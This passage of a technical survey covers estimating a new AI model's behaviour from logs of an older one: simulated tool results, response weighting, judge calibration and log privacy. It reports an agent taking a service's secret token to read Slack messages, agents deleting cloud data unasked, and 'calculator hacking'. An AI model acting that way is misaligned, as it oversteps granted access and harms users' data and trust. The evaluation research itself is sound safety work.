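A new model can often regenerate a chat reply from the text of the conversation alone. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. If the new model runs a command that the logged model never ran, the log has no result for it. Evaluators also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

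Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to coding agents. The simulator had four sources of information:

- the original run, so that it could return the logged result if the new agent made an identical call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
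- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The original run also lets the simulator reproduce failures. If a service was down when the old agent called it, the new agent gets the same error. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the original ending of a task and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

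This result shows only that one judge couldn't tell simulated endings from real ones, after eight rounds of improving the prompts for both the simulator and the judge. It is more useful to know whether simulation reproduces the real rates of misaligned behavior, and it came close when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools. In later simulations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending was picked as the real one 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for Astra. These lower figures may reflect a better judge, a worse simulation or a change in the tasks.

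OpenAI has since used the method on two releases. The method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. Seriously misaligned actions are those that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

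Astra's simulation produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. With so few cases, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%, if chance affected the two runs independently. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol, though. In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

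These results cover only tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could recover. A company that doesn't save the state of the files when a task begins can't add it later, and the tasks it loses may be the most complex ones. Very long tasks are especially difficult. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in long runs that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed, and notes that replays may not repeat the same actions.

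### Simulators that learn from the log

A company can also train a simulator on its logs instead of giving a general language model access to old files. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how an environment responds to an agent. In an online shopping task, for example, the new agent enters a search, the simulator generates a representation of the next page, and the agent chooses its next action. The simulator also predicts the reward at each step. Averaging the total reward over many simulated tasks gives an estimate of the agent's performance.

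The simulator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a representation of the whole page. A simulator that wrote the page token by token could make an early mistake that ruined the rest of the page. The method also steers the simulator toward pages that fit the new agent's likely later actions. This steering is an approximation, because a real web page doesn't depend on what its reader will do next.

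The researchers tested six combinations of task and agent. In five of them, they created versions of one agent that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random, and checked whether the simulator ranked them correctly. The sixth combined versions of two agents. The simulator's rank correlation with real performance, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. Self-normalized weighting averaged 0.48 and plain inverse propensity weighting averaged −0.61. Weighting failed here, as it does for long responses, because the probability ratios grew as large as $e^{35}$, which is more than $10^{15}$.

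The evidence for the simulator is still limited. With only five versions, the correlations are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the lowest ran from −0.91 to 1. It is also much easier to recognize that an agent is worse when it acts at random most of the time than when it is a slightly weaker model. Liu and colleagues note that their results concern rankings, so a company can't yet rely on the method to predict a success rate. The method also requires access to the new model's internal representations, which its developer has but an API customer usually doesn't.

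The table compares the ways of supplying tool results.

| Source of tool results | What the company must keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged results for identical calls | Every call and its result | No results for new calls |
| Commands run on restored files | The files as they were when the task began | Doesn't cover outside services |
| A language model that imitates the tools | Both of the above, plus examples from other tasks | May invent plausible but wrong results |
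| A simulator trained on the log | Many complete tasks with rewards | Little evidence beyond rankings |

For coding agents, restored files are the safest starting point, because most commands then produce real results and the language model has to imitate only the remaining ones. A trained simulator is more attractive when nobody can restore the environment, as with a website that has since changed.

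### Later turns and changing use

Regenerating one reply doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. For example, the old model might have asked which invoice the user meant, and the user might have answered "the March one". That answer makes little sense if the new model didn't ask. Williams and colleagues therefore delete everything after the sampled message.

A less obvious problem is that the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and these affect how the new model responds. Suppose either model has a 50% chance of making a mistake right after a reply that contains one, perhaps because it defends what it said. After a good reply, the old model makes a mistake 0.1% of the time and the new model 1% of the time. In long conversations of its own, the new model would make a mistake in about 2.0% of its replies. Regeneration would give an estimate of about 1.1%,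 because the old model's earlier replies contain very few mistakes.

The comparison between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's own conversations includes this effect, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its earlier replies. The largest resulting error was the factor of about 2.5 mentioned above. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Both results come from similar chat models and may not hold for a model that changes how people work with it.

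Simulating further turns requires a simulated user. In its tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI uses simulated users who respond to the model, and grades every reply instead of only the last. These tests can reveal problems that develop over a long exchange. But OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult, so the model's failure rates in these tests don't estimate its failure rates in ordinary use.

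People's use of a model also changes over time, even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehavior each week. In the median comparison, the rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a deployment. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

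Recent data can't help with a feature that doesn't exist yet. If the new model will be able to send email, none of the old conversations show what people will ask it to send. The company has to write contexts that involve the new feature or collect them from a limited release.

### Rare failures

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

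An audit that finds nothing new still sets an upper limit on how common an unknown problem could be. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They concluded that any kind they missed occurred no more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a misbehavior would appear 20 times on average in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit finds any misbehavior that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is the audit's retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

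A company can learn more from the same number of regenerated replies by using stratified sampling, which takes more conversations from risky groups and then corrects the results for those groups' larger share of the sample. Suppose a new model fails on 1 in 100,000 messages, and 90% of these failures occur on the 1% of messages that a classifier marks as risky. A uniform sample of 200,000 messages would contain about two failures. If half the sample came from the risky messages instead, it would contain about 90.

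The evaluator then weights each risky message by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, as in inverse propensity weighting. This reduces the standard error by slightly more than half. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the classifier misses. The sample has about a 10% chance of containing one, which would roughly double the estimate.

A classifier trained on the old model's failures may miss the new model's, so a company needs to keep sampling from the messages that look safe. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* page introduces LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety evaluation.

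Some failures are rare because the model seldom makes them even when given the same context again. Regenerating the reply many times can reveal a failure that a single attempt would probably miss, but this provides little information about other contexts. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. It compares methods only in a very simple setting, where the model produces a single token by greedy decoding.

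### Public conversations in place of private logs

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its logs, but they can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for a first look at a model but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

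*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in production, although the models that wrote the original WildChat replies did not. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

Responses regenerated from logged conversations are much less useful for predicting faults that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. In six categories related to agents' work, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. This ratio can become huge when a behavior almost never appears, but predictions in these categories were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling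 error.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone doesn't show whether the reasoning contained doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. It could also mean that common faults, such as invented facts, largely determine the Petri scores too. They don't know which explanation is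 right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They could check the WildChat forecasts against production rates only for OpenAI's models, because the other companies' logs are private.

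## Estimating how users would have judged the new model

No user has seen the new model's regenerated answers, so an evaluator must either reweight users' reactions to the old model's answers or predict how users would react to the new ones. Reweighting works for short decisions, but for long answers prediction is usually the only practical option, and it needs some trustworthy labels.

### Why weighting whole responses fails

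The weight of a whole response is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. If the log probability of the old model's tokens is, on average, 0.01 nats lower under the new model, the total divergence $D$ over a 500-token response is 5 nats.

The logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small terms, so it should be roughly normal, which makes the weights themselves roughly lognormal. The weights must also average 1, and for a lognormal distribution this means that the logarithm has a variance of $2D$. The effective sample size of $n$ records is then about

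$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{E[w^2]}=n\,e^{-2D}$$

With $D=5$, a million records have an effective sample size of about 45, and fewer than 800 of them account for half of the total weight. The table gives the effective sample size of a million records for other lengths and divergences.

| Tokens per response | 0.001 nats per token | 0.01 nats per token | 0.03 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
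| 50 | 905,000 | 368,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 819,000 | 135,000 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 670,000 | 18,000 | 6 |
| 500 | 368,000 | 45 | Under 1 |
| 1,000 | 135,000 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because at 1,000 tokens and 0.01 nats per token, matching 1,000 direct trials would take about 500 billion records. The effective sample size that an evaluator calculates from a real log may be misleadingly high, because the records with the largest weights are so rare that the log may not contain any.

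Evaluators often try to rescue such estimates by capping or smoothing the weights. Landesberg and Narayan expected smoothing to work when they tested it for *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and had five systems answer each one. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The other systems were:

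- a copy of the logging policy that sampled with a different seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with an unusual system prompt about parallel universes
- Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the judge. The smoothing method replaced each raw weight with one that changed steadily with the judge's score, while keeping the average weight at 1.

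| System | Effective sample size, raw weights | After smoothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26% | 99% | 0.80 |
| Unusual prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 0.49 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 0.19 |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 85% | 0.26 |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size above 80% for every system, but the resulting estimates put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Self-normalized weighting without smoothing was right 38% of the time. With five systems, four of the ten pairs include the misleading one, so a method that recognized only that system and guessed on the other six pairs would be right 70% of the time on average.

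The high effective sample size partly explains this. When the weights are nearly equal, every system's estimate is close to the log's average. The log contained few answers as bad as the misleading system's, so reweighting it could not show how badly that system would score.

### Measuring coverage

Landesberg and Narayan therefore propose a direct measure of coverage, shown in the last column of the table. They first calculate how unlikely each response is under the new model, averaged over its tokens. They then find the level that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below. Coverage is the share of logged responses that also fall below it, so an identical model should get about 0.9. They recommend weighting only if coverage is at least 0.70, which only the copy achieved. They chose this threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with about 5,000 records.

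They also prove a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate that weights logged outcomes:

$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is the coverage, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes within the covered region, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models distribute their responses inside that region. Smoothing cannot recover information that is missing from the log.

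Low coverage explains only part of the inflation. For the larger model, $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is about 2, but the researchers put the total inflation at about 24 times, so most of it must come from $\chi^2$. The system with the unusual prompt had better coverage but a larger inflation, about 60 times. Low coverage is still a good reason to reject a log, but passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

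Coverage also falls quickly as responses get longer. In a simulation with exactly known probabilities, coverage dropped from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400 tokens for medium and large differences between the models. The error from weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Scoring new responses directly gave an error of about 0.01 at every length.

The simulation matters because the Chatbot Arena test also suffered from unreliable token probabilities, and the researchers could not fully separate this problem from the lack of coverage. The copy's raw weights should all have been 1, but errors in the recomputed probabilities reduced the effective sample size to only 26% of the actual one. The researchers also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let callers obtain the probability of an existing response from their chat models, so many companies can't calculate such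 weights at all.

### Calibrating a judge

The alternative is to regenerate the answers and have a judge score them. However, judges often prefer longer answers whether or not they are better. Landesberg and Narayan reduce such errors by collecting reference labels for a small share of answers and using them to estimate the expected label for each judge score.

Suppose labeled answers with judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have average labels of 50, 58, 54 and 70, with equally many answers at each score. A higher score should not lead to a lower prediction, so the method, called isotonic regression, merges the middle two groups and predicts their average, 56, for both. A new answer with a judge score of 80 then gets a predicted label of 56. The version the researchers recommend first combines the judge's score with the answer's length, then applies isotonic regression to the combined number.

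The final estimate averages these predictions and adds a correction:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(s_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j\in L}\left(y_j-f^{(-j)}(s_j)\right)$$

where $f$ converts a judge score $s$ into a predicted label, $L$ is the set of $m$ labeled answers and $y_j$ is a label. To calculate each correction, the method refits the conversion without the group of records that includes $j$, because a fitted curve looks too accurate on its own data.

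The table averages results over samples of 500 to about 5,000 messages, with labels for 5% to 100% of them. The error is on a scale from 0 to 1 and excludes the misleading system.

| Method | Pairs in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weighting | 38% | 0.160 |
| Smoothed weighting | 47% | 0.025 |
| Uncalibrated judge on new answers | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge on new answers | 94% | 0.026 |
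| Calibrated judge plus smoothed weighting (doubly robust) | 94% | 0.026 |

Smoothed weighting had as small an error as the calibrated judge, even though it could not rank the systems. This is probably because the remaining systems all performed about as well as the logging policy, so an estimate close to the log's average was never far off. A company that checked only the typical error would not notice that the method failed to rank the systems.

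Calibration improved the ranking by only about three percentage points, but it made the estimated scores and their uncertainty much more reliable. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the uncalibrated scores never contained the true value. About 95% of the intervals did after calibration, with 2,000 resampled datasets used to capture the uncertainty in the calibration itself. Adding the logged answers through a doubly robust estimator did not help, because their weights contributed mostly noise.

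With all the messages and labels for 5% of the logging policy's answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. But 5% is not always the best share. With 1,000 messages and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration. The researchers derive a rule for dividing a budget between judge scores and labels:

$$\frac{m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a judge score}}{\text{cost of a label}}}\times\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

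One variance measures the error per label from the calibration, and the other measures the error per message from the choice of messages. In this example their ratio was 0.45, so the company should label about 17% of answers. If a label cost 100 times as much as a judge score, the best share to label would be about 7%.

Calibration can produce wrong estimates if the labeled answers are not representative. In a separate test with preferences between two answers, answer A won 51% of the pairs. When the researchers changed this share to 30% or 70% only in the calibration data, the estimates were off by 0.14. A log in which dissatisfied users leave most of the ratings could cause the same kind of error.

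An older method avoids this error by estimating how often the judge approves good answers and how often it approves bad ones. Suppose these rates are 80% and 40%, and the judge approves 64% of the new model's answers. The share of good answers is then (0.64 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 60%. But when the labels were representative, this method's confidence intervals were nine times wider, because dividing by the difference between the two rates magnifies every error.

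### Auditing the judge for each new model

A calibration based on the old model's answers may be inaccurate for the new model's. For example, the judge might overrate a flattering tone that the old model rarely used. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect 50 to 200 labels for each new model's answers and test whether the labels differ from the predictions on average.

The copy, the larger model and the system with the unusual prompt passed this audit. The misleading system failed, with labels that averaged 0.31 below the predictions. The judge still ranked it last, but the company should not report the system's estimated score. The company should either recalibrate with labels for that system or rely on the labels alone.

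The audit detects large errors more reliably than small ones. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02 and could easily miss a bias of 0.03. Detecting a bias of 0.02 would take about 800 labels. Errors can also cancel out, as they can in an average weight. If the judge overrates coding answers by 0.1 and underrates writing answers by 0.1, the audit will miss both errors when the model gives equal numbers of each.

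Because the reference labels came from GPT-5, the experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that either can predict users' reactions. Both models came from OpenAI and received the same grading instructions, so they may share biases that the audit cannot detect.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 257 programming problems and checked the answers with unit tests. Labeling 10% of the answers made the error 32% lower than the uncalibrated judge's. GPT-4o mini failed the audit when it judged its own code, which passed the tests 6.5 percentage points less often than predicted. The researchers advise against letting a model judge itself without such an audit.

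Studies of real users are less encouraging. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four judges to predict whether users had liked parts of personalized research reports. The judges received the same context as the users, with six examples. Users had liked two thirds of the items, so always predicting "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a similar problem for judges that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. The new design won most of the tests in published collections, so a judge that always picks the new design is right 75% to 85% of the time. The only version of the judge that passed the paper's other checks had inconclusive results on new tests.

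A company can release the new model to a few users and use their real outcomes as reference labels. Suppose 200 randomly chosen users try it and 60% succeed. The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points. If a judge's scores explain half of the variation in these outcomes, combining the outcomes with the judge's scores for a large sample of regenerated answers reduces the margin to about 4.8 points. If the scores explain none of the variation, the margin stays the same. The correction term removes the judge's bias in either case, so the main loss from using a poor judge is the money spent on it.

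### Learning from a small randomized experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis prove in a May 2026 paper that a company can estimate each model's value by combining regenerated answers with users' outcomes from a small randomized experiment. The large log in which users chose their own models can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't necessary.

Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is $x$ and the answer is $m$. The value of model $a$ in that context is

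$$q(x,a)=E_{m\sim a(x)}\left[r^*(x,m)\right]$$

For each context $x$, the evaluator generates answers from model $a$, looks up how users in the experiment rated such answers, and averages the ratings to get $q(x,a)$. Averaging $q(x,a)$ over all contexts gives the model's overall value.

For example, suppose half of users prefer short summaries. Short summaries satisfy them 90% of the time and long ones 30%. For the other users, the rates are 50% and 70%. Model A writes short summaries 20% of the time and model B 90% of the time. If 90% of the users in each group pick the model that suits them better, the log shows A succeeding 64% of the time and B 81%. Both figures are too high as estimates for all users, because most users chose the model that suited them.

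In an experiment with random assignment, short summaries succeed 70% of the time and long ones 50%. Regenerating the summaries shows that model A writes short ones 20% of the time and model B 90%. Combining these figures gives the correct success rates, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54 for A and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 for B. Using the log's success rates for short and long summaries instead would give 0.66 and 0.78, because those rates also depend on which users received each length.

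The theorem covers only models included in the experiment, but the same reasoning extends to a later model C if its answers stay within the range the experiment covered. If C writes short summaries half the time, its value is 0.60. But if C produces interactive charts, the experiment contains no information about how users would react.

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users can switch back to their preferred model |
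| Regeneration produces the same kinds of answers as real use, and the experiment covered them | A missing tool result, or a new kind of answer |
| Users would react to the same answer in the same way in the log, the experiment and future use | Expectations rise as people get used to better models |
| The model affects the outcome only through its answer | One model is slower, or users can see its name |
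| Users' unrecorded traits don't affect the answer, and each use has a single round | The user's follow-up messages shape later answers |
| The experiment covers the same mix of contexts as future use | Only volunteers or paying customers took part |

The single-round assumption excludes many uses of an assistant. In a long conversation, an impatient user may ask for shorter answers and also give lower ratings. The user's patience then affects both the later answers and the ratings, so the experiment no longer gives a fair score for each kind of answer.

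Long answers also make the range hard to check. A 500-word answer will almost never appear twice, so an evaluator can't look up its average outcome and must fit a model that predicts it from the outcomes of similar answers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that its predictions will be accurate for answers unlike any in the experiment.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of fitting such a model. One used only the experiment, one used only the log, one used the log to find useful features of the text, and three combined both sets of outcomes. For one test, they took records in which 20 models had summarized 48 news articles and a judge had scored the summaries. They resampled these records to create logs and experiments, then measured how much quality was lost by following each method's recommendation instead of picking the best model for each article.

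With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental records, the average loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 experimental records, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. Across 48 settings, the best method on average pools both sources and uses the experimental data to determine how much to rely on the log.

In a second test, on coding tasks, the features learned from the log described the size and focus of each code change. They helped when the outcome mainly measured how tidy the change was, but not when it mainly measured whether the change fixed the problem. How useful the log is therefore depends on whether it records something closely related to the outcome the company cares about. Both tests used artificial experiments and existing answers, and the researchers recommend confirming any decision with a live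 randomized trial.

### Borrowing labels from similar answers

Sometimes a company has human labels only for the old model's answers. It could correct the judge by its average error on those answers, but this can make the estimate worse if the two models write differently. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, give more weight to labeled answers that resemble the new model's answers:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\right)$$

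Here $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $\tilde z_j$ is a message with the new model's answer, $z_i$ is a message with the old model's answer, and $g_i$ is a human label. The weights come from optimal transport. An embedding model turns each message and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The simplest form of the method weights each labeled answer by the share of new answers that are closest to it. The version used in the experiments spreads the weight more smoothly over nearby answers.

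Suppose short answers succeed 70% of the time and long ones 50%, but the judge scores short answers at 0.6 and long ones at 0.7. The old model wrote short answers 20% of the time, and the new model writes them 90% of the time. The judge's average score for the new model is 0.61, while the true value is 0.68. The judge overrated the old answers by 0.14 on average, and subtracting that from 0.61 would give 0.47. Weighting the errors by similarity to the new model's answers, which are 90% short and 10% long, instead adds 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07, which gives 0.68.

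This method doesn't need token probabilities, and it only requires similar labeled answers for every kind of new answer, rather than exact overlap. It also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar answers, which may not hold for factual details. Two answers about medication could have nearly the same meaning but differ by one digit in the dose, and a judge that misses the error would be right about one and wrong about the other.

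The method may also need many labels. One term in the proven error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways the answers vary. If $d_0$ is 5, halving this term takes 32 times as many labels. The weights make little difference if the judge is nearly perfect.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by predicting how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of a pool of opponents. The judges were groups of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. The table shows the average error when the judges decided by majority vote. The doubly robust estimator used weights from a classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart.

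| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge corrected by its average error | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| Doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.088 |

The improvement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain because OTROPE's error varied widely across the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.083. The results also depend on how the method measures similarity. Replacing the embedding model with simple word counts raised the error from 0.029 to 0.114 for GPT-4 but lowered it from 0.013 to 0.007 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests covered only single answers, and the researchers leave testing on conversations to future work.

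### Weighting only the choice of tool and style

Weighting remains useful if the same model writes the text and only a few coarse decisions change. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied it to an assistant that discussed people's fitness data with them. At each turn, the assistant could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and could answer concisely or in detail. The weight for a turn is the product of two ratios, one for the tool and one for the style, so longer answers don't add more ratios.

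Seven students took part and rated 280 of 350 turns. The system had not recorded propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers. For tools, the estimated probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of this size could turn a true propensity of 0.30 into 0.14, which would more than double the weight. The researchers capped weights at 50, but the cap affected at most 0.29% of them and doesn't correct errors in weights below 50.

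They compared a policy that always used a tool with one that never did. On a combined score of satisfaction, tool success and engagement, always using a tool scored 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlapped considerably. The ranking also depended on the score, since never using a tool did better on satisfaction alone and on an unweighted sum of tool success and engagement.

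The estimated effects differed greatly between groups. Always using a tool appeared to help users with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, but to harm those with low literacy and high confidence. With seven people divided among four groups, these estimates are weak evidence about such users in general. But a company with enough data should report results for each group, because an average can hide differences like these.

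A larger log with recorded propensities would remove much of this uncertainty. But Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately, so their method still wouldn't show how a tool policy would affect a whole conversation.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the length of the responses, how much the two models differ and which labels the company has.

| What the company is evaluating | How close the models are | Available labels | Method |
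|---|---|---|---|
| One short decision, such as a tool name | Any distance, if the log has overlap | User outcomes with recorded propensities | Weight the logged outcomes |
| A new rule for tools, styles or prompts | The same model writes the text | User outcomes with recorded propensities | Weight that decision only |
| Long answers | Near-copies, with coverage of at least 0.70 | User outcomes and token probabilities | Try weighting, and compare it with scores for regenerated answers |
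| Long answers | Different models, similar kinds of answers | User outcomes from a randomized experiment | Regenerate and score with a model fitted to the experiment |
| Long answers | Different models | A few hundred labels for the new answers | Regenerate, calibrate a judge and audit it |
| Long answers | Different models, similar kinds of answers | Human labels for old answers only | Regenerate and correct the judge by similarity, as a provisional estimate |
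| Long answers | Different models | None | Collect labels before making claims about users |
| Whole conversations or agents' tasks | Any distance | Any | Run a live test |

A company with token probabilities can judge how close the two models are by averaging $-\ln w$ over the log, which estimates the total divergence $D$. If it has 10,000 records and needs an effective sample size of at least 1,000, then by the lognormal formula $D$ can be at most about 1.15 nats. If the models diverge by 0.01 nats per token, answers can be up to about 115 tokens long.

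For agent tasks, the learned simulator that Liu and colleagues propose can help narrow the candidates before a live test. It doesn't require propensities and can learn from a log that mixes several unknown models.

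## Privacy and what it costs the evaluation

To regenerate a response faithfully, a company needs everything the old model received, including files, saved memories and tool results. These inputs are also the most revealing part of the log. To rerun the question to the accounting assistant about unpaid invoices, the company needs the invoices themselves, which name customers who may never have used the assistant or agreed to anything. Deleting the invoices protects these customers, but then the company can't test a new model on that request.

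### What each field reveals

| Stored item | What it can reveal | What the evaluation loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Health, work, beliefs and other people's affairs | Any chance to regenerate the response |
| Files and tool results | Whole documents, mailboxes or databases | Tasks that depend on them |
| Saved memories | A profile built up over many conversations | The effects of personalization |
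| Response | Much of the context, because answers repeat it | The link between what users saw and how they reacted |
| Later messages | How the user felt and what happened next | Some of the most informative outcomes |
| Identifiers and times | Which conversations belong to one person, and when that person works | Return visits, and correct margins of error for repeat users |
| Token log-probabilities | The text itself, to someone who can run the model | Weights for whole responses |
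| Decoding seed | The response, if the context and the model still exist | The ability to repeat a draw |
| Hash of a document | Whether a guessed document was in the context | A cheap way to store repeated text |
| Propensity of a coarse choice | Almost nothing | Weights for that choice |

Later messages can reveal faults that nothing else in the log would show. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, which became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

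People can use token log-probabilities to recover deleted text. Consider the model that continued "The weather today is cold and" with "grey", "overcast" or "windy", at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a company deletes the response but keeps the prompt and each token's log-probability, and the first is −1.20. Anyone who can run the model will find that only "overcast" matches, because ln 0.3 is about −1.20. They can then add that word to the prompt and work out the next one in the same way. Rounding differences may leave several rare tokens that fit equally well, but after a wrong guess the later log-probabilities usually stop matching.

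Someone can also use the logged values to confirm a guess about deleted context. If they suspect that a missing file named one of ten illnesses, they can run the model with each illness and see which one reproduces those values. An engineer with the full context, the same software and the seed may be able to regenerate the response directly. The seed isn't needed if the model used greedy decoding.

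A company should therefore delete log-probabilities together with the text. Deleting them takes nothing more away from the evaluation, because weighting a response requires the new model's probability for the same text, which nobody can calculate once the text is gone. Hashes of short or predictable texts can also reveal the text, since anyone can hash a list of likely phone numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

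### Opt-outs and other exclusions

Leaving some conversations out of the log fully protects the people in them, but it can bias every estimate. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from users who had opted out, temporary chats, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, except in a separate study of employees' coding tasks. They also excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. They applied the same filters to the conversations they used to check their forecasts, so their reported accuracy doesn't measure how well the method works for the excluded users and products.

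For example, suppose 30% of conversations come from users who opt out, and these users meet a certain fault twice as often as others. The fault occurs in 2% of their conversations and 1% of everyone else's. The true rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.3%, but the log shows 1%. With a million logged conversations, the margin of error would be only 0.02 percentage points, so the company would be very confident in a figure that is almost a quarter too low. In general, if $q$ is the excluded share and $k$ is how many times as often the excluded users meet the fault, then

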